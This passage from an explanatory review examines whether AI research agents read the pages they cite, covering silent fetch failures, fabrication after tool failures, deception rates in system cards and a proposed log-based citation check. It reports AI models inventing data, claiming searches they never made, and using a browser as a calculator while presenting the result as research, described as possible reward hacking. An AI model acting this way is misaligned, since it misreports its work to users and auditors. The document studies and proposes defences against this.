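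The best evidence that reading matters comes from comparing the two conditions in which models were told to match their claims to the evidence. With the full documents, Luna scored 0.36 points lower and Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 points lower than without them. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either model, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

But the models with documents had other advantages. They started with sources that an earlier run had selected, so they didn't have to search and could use the whole run for writing. To isolate the effect of reading, the researchers would need another condition in which agents searched as usual but had to open every page they cited.

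The reports written from documents were also 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals, which left more room for qualifications. Length alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Luna's longest reports were written from documents without instructions, and they scored worse than its shorter reports written with both. In the main audit, a system's longer reports also tended to score slightly worse than its shorter ones. However, the reports written with both documents and instructions contained about 10% fewer main conclusions than the originals, so the models may have improved their averages partly by dropping weak claims.

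The instructions also closely match the judge's criteria. A model told to avoid conclusive language will probably score better just by hedging more. This may explain much of Sonnet 5's improvement with instructions alone, but Luna received the same instructions and barely improved until it also had the documents.

The results suggest that a model needs both the full text and a reason to use it carefully. An agent that has read only a snippet can't report limitations found elsewhere in the paper, even if it is trying to be accurate. Making agents open more pages would address this, but an agent that prefers a clean conclusion may still leave the limitations out.

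### Which claims a snippet can support

A snippet can support a claim if nothing else on the page is likely to change it. The table shows how this test applies to several kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Is a snippet enough? | What the rest of the page could change |
|---|---|---|
| A page with this title exists | Yes | Nothing |
| A simple fact that the snippet states in full, such as a name or a year | Usually | The page may be about someone else with the same name, or may correct the fact further down |
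| A search excerpt reports a certain result | Yes, if the agent says that it saw only an excerpt | The result may apply to only some cases |
| A treatment works | No | The effect may be limited to certain patients, doses or periods |
| One method is better than another | No | The studies may have tested the methods differently |
| A page doesn't mention something | No | The missing point may be anywhere outside the snippet |
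| Most studies agree | No | The studies may have limits that the snippets omit, and other studies may be missing from the results |

It is often harder to tell whether a snippet is enough for a number than for a name or date. A snippet is probably enough to support a simple fact like "The trial enrolled 400 adults." But the meaning of "Fatigue fell by 30%" depends on how the researchers measured fatigue, what they compared it with, and which patients they included. An agent that has seen only this number can use it to decide whether to open the page, but shouldn't present it as the trial's finding.

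Several snippets can sometimes make up for not reading a page. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the agents without page access searched more often than the others, so they could check a possible answer against many sources. This works well for identifying a person who fits six clues, because each snippet can confirm or rule out a different clue. It works less well for finding the limits of a result. If an agent searches ten times for "iron reduces fatigue", the snippets will probably repeat the main finding and leave out the same exception each time.

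## What agents write when a page fails to load or loads only in part

An agent that tries to open a page doesn't always receive it. The site may block automated visitors, require a subscription, or send a page whose text appears only after a browser runs code. The agent still has the title and snippet from its search results, and it has to decide what to write. An error from the tool at least shows that the agent hasn't read the page, but if the tool reports success, the agent has to notice from the text alone that something is missing.

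### How a page can be out of reach

When software requests a page, the site's server replies with a three-digit status code and usually some text. A 200 means the request succeeded, and a 404 means the server found nothing at that address. A 401 means the page requires a login, a 403 means the server refuses access, and a 429 means the server has received too many requests.

The status code describes how the server handled the request, and the server can send any text along with it. For example, if an automated visitor requests an article and the site responds with a page asking it to prove that it is human, the server can still return 200 because it delivered that page successfully.

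| Obstacle | What the agent may receive | Usual status code |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall | The headline and opening paragraphs, or a request to subscribe | Often 200 |
| Block on automated visitors | A refusal, or a test for human visitors | 401, 403 or 429, but sometimes 200 |
| Consent screen | A notice about cookies or privacy | 200 |
| Page that needs scripts | Menus, a footer and perhaps the word "Loading" | 200 |
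| Missing page | An error message, the site's homepage or an unrelated page | 404, but sometimes 200 |
| Truncation | The first part of the page | 200, because the agent's own tool makes the cut |

The simplest page tools download only the server's first response. Many sites send just a frame at first and then fill in the article with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, so these tools miss the article. Other tools use more computing power to load the page in a real browser, wait for the scripts to finish and then read the text.

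A silent fetch failure is a request that reports success but returns something other than the page's content. It can be harder to spot if a second model reads the page for the agent. If that model receives only the page's menus and is asked whether iron tablets reduce fatigue, it might reply that the page contains no relevant information. The agent could then write that the article doesn't discuss fatigue, even though neither model has seen the article.

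### How often a successful request returns no content

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* measured this with 10,307 requests over three days in October 2026. The sample included 2,498 pages from 1,507 sites, most of them from three bands of a popularity ranking. The rest came from sites that cater to AI systems, for instance by listing useful pages for them in a file called llms.txt. The sample also included 4,795 pages that AI systems had cited in ExpertQA, a collection of answers to experts' questions. The remaining requests went to random addresses that didn't exist, to see how each site handles a missing page.

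The study fetched every page twice, once as a plain download and once through a browser. A language model then sorted the plain downloads that returned status 200 by what they contained. A download counted as unusable if it lacked the page's main content or had less than half of the sentences and figures in the browser's version.

Of the 7,293 real pages, 60.2% returned status 200 to the plain download, but 20.9% of those responses were unusable, which is about 920 pages, or one in eight of all pages requested. Open refusals (status 401, 403 or 429) were more common, at 21.5% of all pages.

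The next table shows what the responses with status 200 contained. It includes 172 replies to the made-up addresses, 98 of which are among the 341 responses in the third row.

| Content of the response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main content of the page | 3,575 | 78.4% |
| The page's frame without its main content | 354 | 7.8% |
| An error message or a different page | 341 | 7.5% |
| A test for human visitors | 159 | 3.5% |
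| A refusal of access | 83 | 1.8% |
| A placeholder or unused domain | 27 | 0.6% |
| Only a cookie or consent notice | 21 | 0.5% |

The share of unusable pages was 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites, 23.2% for pages cited in ExpertQA, and 9.8% for pages listed in llms.txt files. The last figure is biased low because the researcher took those pages only from sites with at least two links already known to work.

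Among the cited pages that returned 200, 8.2% were refusals or tests to check that the visitor was human. Two thirds of these came from four sites: Scribd and the scholarly publishers MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. In the part of the sample held back for testing, 35 of 36 MDPI pages were unusable. Papers from MDPI and BioMed Central are free to read, so an agent can be blocked from a paper even when it has no paywall.

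The study probably misses many paywalled articles. It has no category for them, and it detects missing text by comparing the plain download with the browser's version. If a paywall cuts off both versions after the same three opening paragraphs, the comparison shows no missing text, and the page can count as usable.

The automatic labels are also imperfect. They marked 25.5% of the test portion as unusable, but after a second AI system reviewed a sample, the estimate fell to 20.0% (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 27.7%). A human independently labelled 60 of the reviewed items and agreed with the second system on 47 of the 57 that could be decided. "About one in five" is therefore a fair summary, but only for this setup. Both tools ran from one location, identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and mostly obeyed sites' rules for automated visitors, so a commercial agent could be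 blocked more or less often.

Partial loss was common too. Among 3,307 pages where both methods found the main content, the typical plain download kept 98.5% of the text, but 17.3% of the downloads lost more than a tenth, and nearly all of those still counted as usable. In the invented iron trial, the paragraph about patients with normal iron stores would take up less than a tenth of the page, so a loss of that size could remove it.

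Loading pages in a browser recovered the main content for 75% of the empty frames, but took a median of 19.7 seconds per page instead of 1.6. For 6.5% of the pages that the plain download had retrieved properly, the browser failed, returned no text or was blocked.

Silent failures also distort research on citations. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* checked whether live pages still supported the claims that cited them, using 6,156 claim-page pairs from ExpertQA. When every response with status 200 counted as the page, 21.9% of the pages that had supported their claims in 2023 no longer appeared to. When the study excluded unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%. Anyone who downloads cited pages to test an agent's accuracy can likewise blame the agent when the checker never received the page.

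### Catching a silent failure

A few cheap checks catch most silent failures. The best simple detector in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* flags a response if any of these conditions holds:

- The agent asked for a page deep within the site but ended up on the homepage.
- The text closely resembles what the same site returns for a made-up address.
- The text has fewer than 930 characters.

This detector caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed set of 294 and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the usable ones. But 31 of the 99 unusable responses were replies to made-up addresses, which the second check finds easily. The detector caught 79% of the other 68, which came from real pages. Text length alone, with its own cut-off, caught 81% of those 68 with 7% false alarms, so the other two checks added little for pages that an agent would want.

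Suppose an agent opens 1,000 pages with status 200, of which 200 are unusable. At the rates for real pages, the detector would catch 158 of the unusable pages and miss 42. It would also flag about 45 of the 800 good pages. About 5% of the roughly 800 pages that pass would be unusable, compared with 20% of all the pages opened.

The agent could then load only the flagged pages in a browser. In a simulation on 920 pages, this took an average of 5.8 seconds per page, compared with 20.6 seconds for loading every page in a browser. The share of unusable pages that reached the agent without a warning fell from 25.7% to 7.8%.

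When asked to classify responses, the open model Qwen3-32B identified only 57% of the unusable ones and mistook two thirds of the empty frames for content. An agent doing research usually has no instruction to look for this problem, so it may do no better, although larger models probably find it easier. A text classifier trained for the task identified 91% of unusable responses, but it wrongly flagged 13% of usable pages, and 27% of the usable pages from ExpertQA citations.

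None of these checks reliably detects a page that stops partway through. Two long opening paragraphs of a paywalled article can easily exceed 930 characters, and so can an abstract or the first half of a truncated paper. The agent then receives real text from the right page, but only part of it.

### Four responses to a failed page

Suppose an agent tries to open the journal's page about the iron trial and gets a CAPTCHA instead. It still has the title and the sentence from its search results saying that participants on iron reported less fatigue. It can respond in four ways.

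An agent can disclose the failure by writing that it could not open the page and is relying on a search excerpt. The disclosure has to describe the failure accurately. If the agent wrote "The trial does not report results by patient group" because the page failed to load, it would be making a false claim about the paper.

When a page doesn't load fully, the agent can use another source, such as a copy of the paper on a university's website or a news article about the trial. This is often the most helpful response, provided the agent cites the source it read.

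When a page fails to load, an agent can cite it from its search snippet without mentioning the failure. This is a snippet citation, though an auditor who counts requests may record the page as opened.

Finally, the agent might invent the content. For example, it might write that iron reduced fatigue by 30% in women under fifty, a detail that appears nowhere in its context. Such details can come from the title, from similar studies in the model's training data, or from a guess about how a cut-off snippet continues.

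Experiments that break an agent's tools on purpose can show how often agents choose honesty, because the researchers know what each tool returned.

### Partial data and open refusals

Agents give false answers far more often when a tool returns part of the data than when it refuses access. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this in a closed environment with files, small databases and a local server that imitates web services. They wrote 30 tasks, such as adding up revenue from a table. In each run, their software broke one chosen tool call in one of nine ways. Every task included a second way to get the answer, so an agent could still succeed.

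The four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Together they completed 2,100 runs with a fault. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the right one and marked it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A fabricated answer states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The table shows the results for six of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
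|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or misleading data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |

When the tool returned an explicit refusal, either permission denied or login required, 11% to 15% of runs ended in fabrication, regardless of how often the agent retried. When it returned partial data, the rate was 38.3%. That rate is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 partial-data runs the tool's output contained nothing the software could degrade, so the fault had no effect.

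"Fabrication" here includes more than invented data. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. The agent correctly added up the rows it received but didn't detect that the rest were missing. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. When the data was partial or garbled, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

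A second experiment supports the view that the returned content causes the difference. The researchers made the same tool call fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. The gap was 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4 but only 37% to 33% for the smallest Llama model, which fabricated often whatever it received.

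Fabrication also varied by model, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B across all faults. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but in their analysis the type of fault explains about 6% of the variation between runs and the model about 4%. Most of the variation comes from other factors, presumably including the tasks.

Adding an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value helped only when agents could see the failure. It lowered fabrication from 15% to 6% when they were denied permission, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice the gap, and when the researchers removed that step, fabrication with partial data rose to 52%.

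They also added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with code that compares the figures in an answer with the tool outputs. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. The monitor activated only after a visible error, so it never ran in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The wrong total in the revenue example would pass the code's check because it matches the rows the agent received.

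### Failures that look like successes

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models no way to find the right answer. Their 1,024 test items cover 16 fictional company systems, such as a bank's accounts, a warehouse and a hospital's test results. The answer to each item is one exact value, such as the balance of a numbered account. The software forces the model to call the right tool, which returns the same useless response however often the model tries.

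Of the eight kinds of failure, two return an error and six return the status "ok" with something that doesn't answer the question. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. The main analysis uses the 688 items that fall within the tool's stated scope.

A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not answering, such as a policy that doesn't exist. The table compares a neutral prompt with a typical product prompt, which tells the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns.

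| Response from the tool | Reported status | Dishonest, product prompt | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% | 8.1% |
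| Server error | error | 0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout | error | 0% | 1.2% |

With the product prompt, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the rate of dishonesty depended heavily on what the tool returned, and was highest when something else appeared where the value should have been.

The 45.3% includes responses that pass the useless content on as the answer, for example by giving an account balance as "#Zx!!", because Sethi and colleagues count these as fabrication too. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is much more dangerous, since anyone would notice that "#Zx!!" isn't a sum of money, but the published rates don't separate the two.

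The researchers also tried the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. Overall dishonesty was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI, compared with 14.1% for their own product prompt. They examined the prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

Dishonesty fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when a short added instruction required the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and listed what counts as a failure. With instructions that told the model to check the tool's output but didn't require a status line, the rate was 4.5% to 6.5%. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment can't show how often the status line would make a model report a failure when its tool had worked.

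### From company databases to web pages

The two studies' results on truncation seem to conflict. When text was cut off before the requested value, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 3 of 86 cases (3.5%). When data was partial, the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested fabricated in 38.3% of runs. The studies used different models and scoring, but the difference more likely comes from where the cut falls. The requested value was plainly missing in the first study, whereas an agent in the second could still compute a total from half a table.

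If the page for the iron trial cuts off after the methods, the gap is easy to notice. A cut after the main results is more dangerous, even though it leaves the agent with more of the page, because the agent has a clear finding and no sign that a paragraph about patient groups should follow.

Neither study used live web pages, which affects how far the results apply to them. A model can't have learned the balance of a fictional account in training, but it may well have learned something about iron tablets and fatigue, which makes it easier to write a plausible sentence about a page that didn't load. Some of those sentences will be true, so a test on real pages would need to check where each claim came from as well as whether it is right.

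When a page fails to open, a web agent usually still has a search snippet from it. In the tests of refused access, the agent got only an error message and no data from that source. Because a snippet is a plausible fragment of the missing page, the web agent's situation is closer to having partial data, which caused the most trouble. The rate of 11% to 15% after refusals may therefore be too low for web research, although no experiment here tests this directly.

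Some web failures, such as a CAPTCHA page, should be easier to recognise than the fictional ones because they don't look like medical findings. But a homepage or a set of menus may contain words related to the question, and Qwen3-32B's poor results with empty frames suggest that models can miss these failures.

The finding most likely to hold in other settings is that agents report failures more honestly when they can see them. Designers of page tools could make silent failures visible, for instance by returning an error whenever a page has suspiciously little text. The exact percentages are much less likely to hold, since they depend on how often each kind of failure occurs and on what else the agent has to work with.

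### Tests with a broken browser

OpenAI has tested models on questions that require browsing while the browsing tool doesn't work. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives a deception rate of 61% for the older o3 model and 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. A response counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have looked something up when the browser had failed.

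OpenAI attributes the improvement to training the model on tasks where tools were switched off or returned error codes, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The test closely resembles that training, so the model might do worse on failures it wasn't trained on, such as a page that returns status 200 but contains only menus.

The improvement then levelled off. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which every call to the browser returns an error. GPT-5.1 Thinking misled the user in 9.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 9.1%, but in samples of ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two models.

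This is higher than the 0% to 1.2% that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached when its tools reported errors. The models, questions and graders all differ, but memory may also explain part of the gap. A model with a broken browser can often produce an answer about the real world from memory, but it has nothing to recall about a fictional bank account.

The same report also tests how the model answers questions about missing images. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a deceptive answer in 54% of cases, and in 88.8% when the prompt also set strict output rules, such as giving only a whole number. OpenAI explains that the model put following the format ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer. An instruction to support every sentence with a citation might have a similar effect on a research agent that can't open its sources, since the format leaves no room to say that a page didn't load.

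OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception by having the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations, with personal details removed. One of the behaviours it counts is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the same method and finds that some rates are higher and others lower than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, though OpenAI suspects that removing the personal details caused false alarms. These estimates reflect everyday use better than a test with a broken browser does, but they combine all kinds of requests, so they can't show what a model does when a page fails to load.

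### News publishers that block AI crawlers

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the test that comes closest to real blocked pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

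Some of the publishers used a file called robots.txt to block the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The file lists the parts of a site that crawlers should stay away from, but a crawler can ignore it. The researchers expected the tools to decline when they had no access to an article.

Most of the tools answered instead of declining, and more than 60% of the answers across 1,600 queries were wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones but also more answers wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

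The results include three of the four responses to a failed page. Copilot often disclosed that it couldn't answer. Other tools used another source, as when ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks its crawler. Tools also commonly invented links, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Some tools may also have cited from a snippet, but the researchers could see only the answers, not the text each tool had received.

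For the same reason, a correct answer doesn't prove that a tool opened the article. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the publisher blocks its crawler. Columbia Journalism Review says this suggests Perplexity may have ignored the block, but notes that a tool can also get information about an article from other pages that refer to it.

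The test is old for the field, and it ran each query only once. Tracing a quotation to its source is also a different task from writing a report. Few people would ask an AI search tool to do it, and a tool can fail at it even if it opens pages without trouble.

Blocks don't explain all the errors, either. The San Francisco Chronicle allows OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner has a content agreement with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten articles and gave no URL for it. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, yet Copilot declined to answer more often than any other tool. A wrong answer about a blocked publisher may therefore have another cause, and researchers could find out only from a log of what the tool searched for and received.

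## How rewards, graders and rules could tie citations to reading

An agent can usually get full marks in training and testing without opening the pages it cites. Training typically rewards a correct final answer, and graders that assess citations usually download the cited pages themselves after the agent has finished. Neither approach checks what text the agent had received when it wrote the cited sentence, although the tool log can show this.

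### What training rewards

Search agents often learn through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question many times, and a program compares each final answer with a reference answer. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps of its successful attempts.

Suppose a model is asked how many adults took part in the invented iron trial. In one attempt it opens the article and finds the number, in another it sees the number in the snippet of a news story, and in a third it guesses. All three answers are "400" and earn a reward of 1, even if one cites the wrong page.

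This reward encourages an agent to open pages when that leads to more correct answers, as it did in the tests by Li and colleagues. But once a snippet has given the agent the short answer, opening the page doesn't increase the reward, even though a sentence in a report often needs support from more of the page.

### Three search agents and their base model

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this kind of training improves citations anyway. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from that model with RLVR. They used the planted-word test described earlier and gave every model the same five passages for a given question.

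In one case, the base model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

In the control runs, which left out the planted words, the models cited a passage from an unrelated question in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The control rate for these passages was 100%, so the base model's rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words is not cause for alarm.

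The table shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited before.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web texts) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

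The trained agents did worse than the base model in eight of the twelve comparisons, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The exception is R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate rose by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers does not make citations more faithful, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, which is half the base model's rate on NQ, so it may have missed a smaller improvement from training.

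They also write that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three sets, but the base model's rate across all three is 145 of 1,123 claims, closer to one in eight. This rate measures how often planted words attract a citation, which may differ from the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use.

The agents had learned to search in several steps, but in this test they couldn't search at all. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Training could therefore still improve citations when agents choose their own sources. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search tasks.

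Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to training and lowering the reward whenever a citation moves to the planted words. This takes little compute because it needs no second model as a judge. However, the planted words always come at the end of a passage, so a model might just learn to avoid citing stray words there. The penalty also wouldn't encourage an agent to open pages, since it can cite a search snippet faithfully without seeing the rest of the page.

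### Graders that check the page afterwards

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, graded the citations of 14 models on research questions. Their software splits a finished report into sentences and pairs each one with the pages it cites. It then downloads those pages and gives each pair three scores of 0 or 1:

- **Link Works** is 1 if the page loads.
- **Relevant Content** is 1 if a model judges that the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
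- **Fact Check** is 1 if a model judges that the page supports the facts in the sentence.

The published algorithm starts from the finished report and doesn't use the tool log. Suppose an agent cites the iron trial for "Participants who took iron reported less fatigue than those who took the placebo." The sentence should score 1 on all three measures, whether the agent read the whole article or copied its search snippet. If the journal's site later blocks the grader's download, the sentence gets 0 for Link Works, even if the agent read the whole article.

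These scores are still useful because they show that a working link is weak evidence of accuracy. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its citations were relevant, but only 47.7% passed Fact Check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Fact Check result, at 76.8%. A reward based on Fact Check would give agents an indirect reason to read, because an agent that has read a page is less likely to misreport it. But an agent that hadn't read the page would earn the same reward whenever the snippet was enough to get the claim right.

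*DeepTRACE* (2026) similarly grades finished answers, with eight measures covering the text, its sources and its citations. It breaks an answer into statements and builds one table of the sources each statement cites and another of the sources that support it. Comparing the tables gives citation accuracy, the share of citations that point to a supporting source, which ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The abstract doesn't mention tool logs, so these figures shouldn't be taken as evidence of which pages the systems opened.

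When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to handle. The limit applied to all tool calls, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of opening pages, and agents with more calls may also have attempted more detailed claims. Still, the result is a reason not to simply require agents to do more research steps.

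### When a browser call is only a calculation

OpenAI has found a case in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The GPT-5.4 system card lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which is slightly misleading because the tool was a browser. According to the system card, earlier research had reported the behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

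In an invented example, a user asks what share of the participants in the iron trial had low iron stores. The model sends "120 / 400" to the browser tool, gets back 0.3, and presents the answer as the result of online research. The arithmetic is right, but the model hasn't checked either number. Counting browser calls can therefore mislead an auditor.

The behaviour is rare. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a model to grade samples of ordinary ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They found 11 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4. They had forecast 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 by having it answer in older conversations. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test setup and the live product.

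The evidence for why the behaviour occurs is much weaker than the evidence that it occurs. The system card's name for it implies that its purpose was to avoid citing sources, which is possible because a calculation returns no page to cite. Williams and colleagues call it reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended. That would fit if training had rewarded browser use regardless of what the model did with the browser. But the rates alone can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as that the model needed a calculator and then described its work badly. Developers could test the reward explanation directly by training the same model with and without the suspected reward and comparing how often the behaviour appeared.

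### A citation check that uses the tool log

The following check would connect a citation to what the agent received. It needs the draft report and a log that contains the full text of every tool result. The check has five steps:

1. **Record access.** For each cited page, collect all the text the agent received from it before writing the draft. Record the level of access as address, title, snippet, extract or summary, part of the text, or all of it.
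2. **Test opened pages.** If the agent opened the page, check that the result is the page's real content and not, for instance, a CAPTCHA or a menu. If it isn't, lower the level of access to whatever the agent had from its search results.
3. **Match the claim.** Look for text from that page that supports the sentence as written, including its scope.
4. **Decide how much access the claim needs.** A snippet is usually enough for a name or a year, but a claim that a treatment works normally needs the full text.
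5. **Act on the citation.** Allow it, relabel it, reopen the page or remove the citation.

The condition for allowing a citation can be written as

allow(c, p) if T(p) supports c and a(p) ≥ r(c)

Here c is the claim, p is the cited page, T(p) is the text the agent received from it, a(p) is the level of access, and r(c) is the level the claim needs. The levels are only roughly in order, so the software should allow some exceptions.

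If a citation doesn't meet the condition, the software first tries to reopen the page, perhaps in a full browser or by requesting the missing part. The agent then rewrites the sentence from the new text, and the software checks it again. If the page still can't be opened but the snippet supports a narrower statement, the agent makes that statement instead and labels it as coming from a search excerpt. If nothing the agent received from the page supports the sentence, the software removes the citation. It also removes the sentence unless another page supports it. The software retries each page only once so that the process doesn't run forever.

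Without the time limit in the first step, an agent could write a claim, then open the page and count its text as the source. The agent can still use text it retrieves during the check to correct the draft, but the log should record that text as a later addition.

### The check on a small invented log

Suppose an agent is writing about iron tablets and tiredness, and its log has four entries:

| Entry | Action | Result |
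|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "iron tablets fatigue trial" | Titles and snippets for the journal article, a newspaper story, a health agency's page, a charity's page and a medical guideline |
| 2 | Open the journal article | Status 200 and 310 characters asking the visitor to prove that they are human |
| 3 | Open the health agency's page | The whole page |
| 4 | Open the guideline | The first 10,000 of 24,000 characters |

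The draft has five citations. The last column shows what the check does first.

| Sentence in the draft | Cited page | Access | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron tablets relieve fatigue in adults. | Journal article | Snippet | Reopen |
| A blood test can measure iron stores. | Health agency | All of the text | Allow |
| The guideline sets no maximum dose. | Guideline | Part of the text | Reopen |
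| The lead researcher called the effect "modest". | Newspaper | Snippet | Reopen |
| One in five participants had stomach pain. | Charity | Snippet | Reopen |

The agent loads the journal article in a full browser and finds the paragraph about patients with normal iron stores. It now writes that iron helped only the participants who started with low stores. The rest of the guideline gives a maximum dose, so the agent has to reverse its third sentence.

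The newspaper's page requires a subscription, but the snippet contains the researcher's quotation, so the agent keeps the sentence and adds that the quotation comes from a search excerpt. The charity's page opens, but neither it nor any of the other pages mentions stomach pain, so the agent removes the sentence.

Only the sentence about the blood test stays unchanged. An auditor counting page requests in the original log would find that the agent opened three of the five cited pages, an open rate of 60%. One of those three requests returned no article, and another returned less than half of the guideline.

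The check can also make mistakes. The simple detector for silent failures described earlier catches about four in five unusable pages, so some would still pass as real content. Matching claims to text requires a judge, probably another language model, which may miss a change of scope. Even a perfect match shows only that the agent had the evidence available when it wrote the sentence, not that it based the claim on that evidence.

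### Citing only opened pages

A simpler rule would let an agent cite only pages it has opened. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's deep research agent may follow this rule. Of the URLs it cited, 3.5% appeared never to have existed, compared with 13.3% for Google's agent.

Their own data give some reason to doubt it. About 10% of the addresses that OpenAI's agent cited didn't load, including the 3.5% with no sign of ever having existed. An agent that can cite only pages it has opened should rarely cite dead ones, unless the pages disappeared before the researchers checked them or the agent read stored copies. A looser rule that allows any address from the search results would explain the figures about as well, because search indexes also contain pages that have since gone offline.

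Whatever OpenAI's agent does, the rule would greatly affect some current systems. In the ResearcherBench audit by Singha Roy and colleagues, it would have removed about four fifths of Luna's cited links and left most of its reports with no citations. The rule is meant to make systems open more pages, and Luna would presumably have to do so.

But the rule depends on what is logged as opening a page. It would forbid an agent from citing a page whose full text came back in the search results, but allow it to cite a page that returned only a CAPTCHA. A better rule would require the agent to have received enough of the page's text to support the claim.

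Any such rule also favours pages that are easy to open. If a journal blocks automated visitors, an agent may replace the original paper with a blog post about it, or keep the claim and leave out the citation. Both make the report worse for readers, who may be able to open the journal's page themselves. If the agent instead cites the paper and says that it read only the search snippet, readers get a link to the best source and know that they need to check it.

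### Labels and stored pages

The label beside each link could be as short as "full text", "abstract", "summary" or "search excerpt". Producing these labels would take almost no work if the log records what each tool returned. A reader who saw "search excerpt" beside most of the links in a medical report would have good reason to be cautious, though the labels wouldn't fix an overstated claim.

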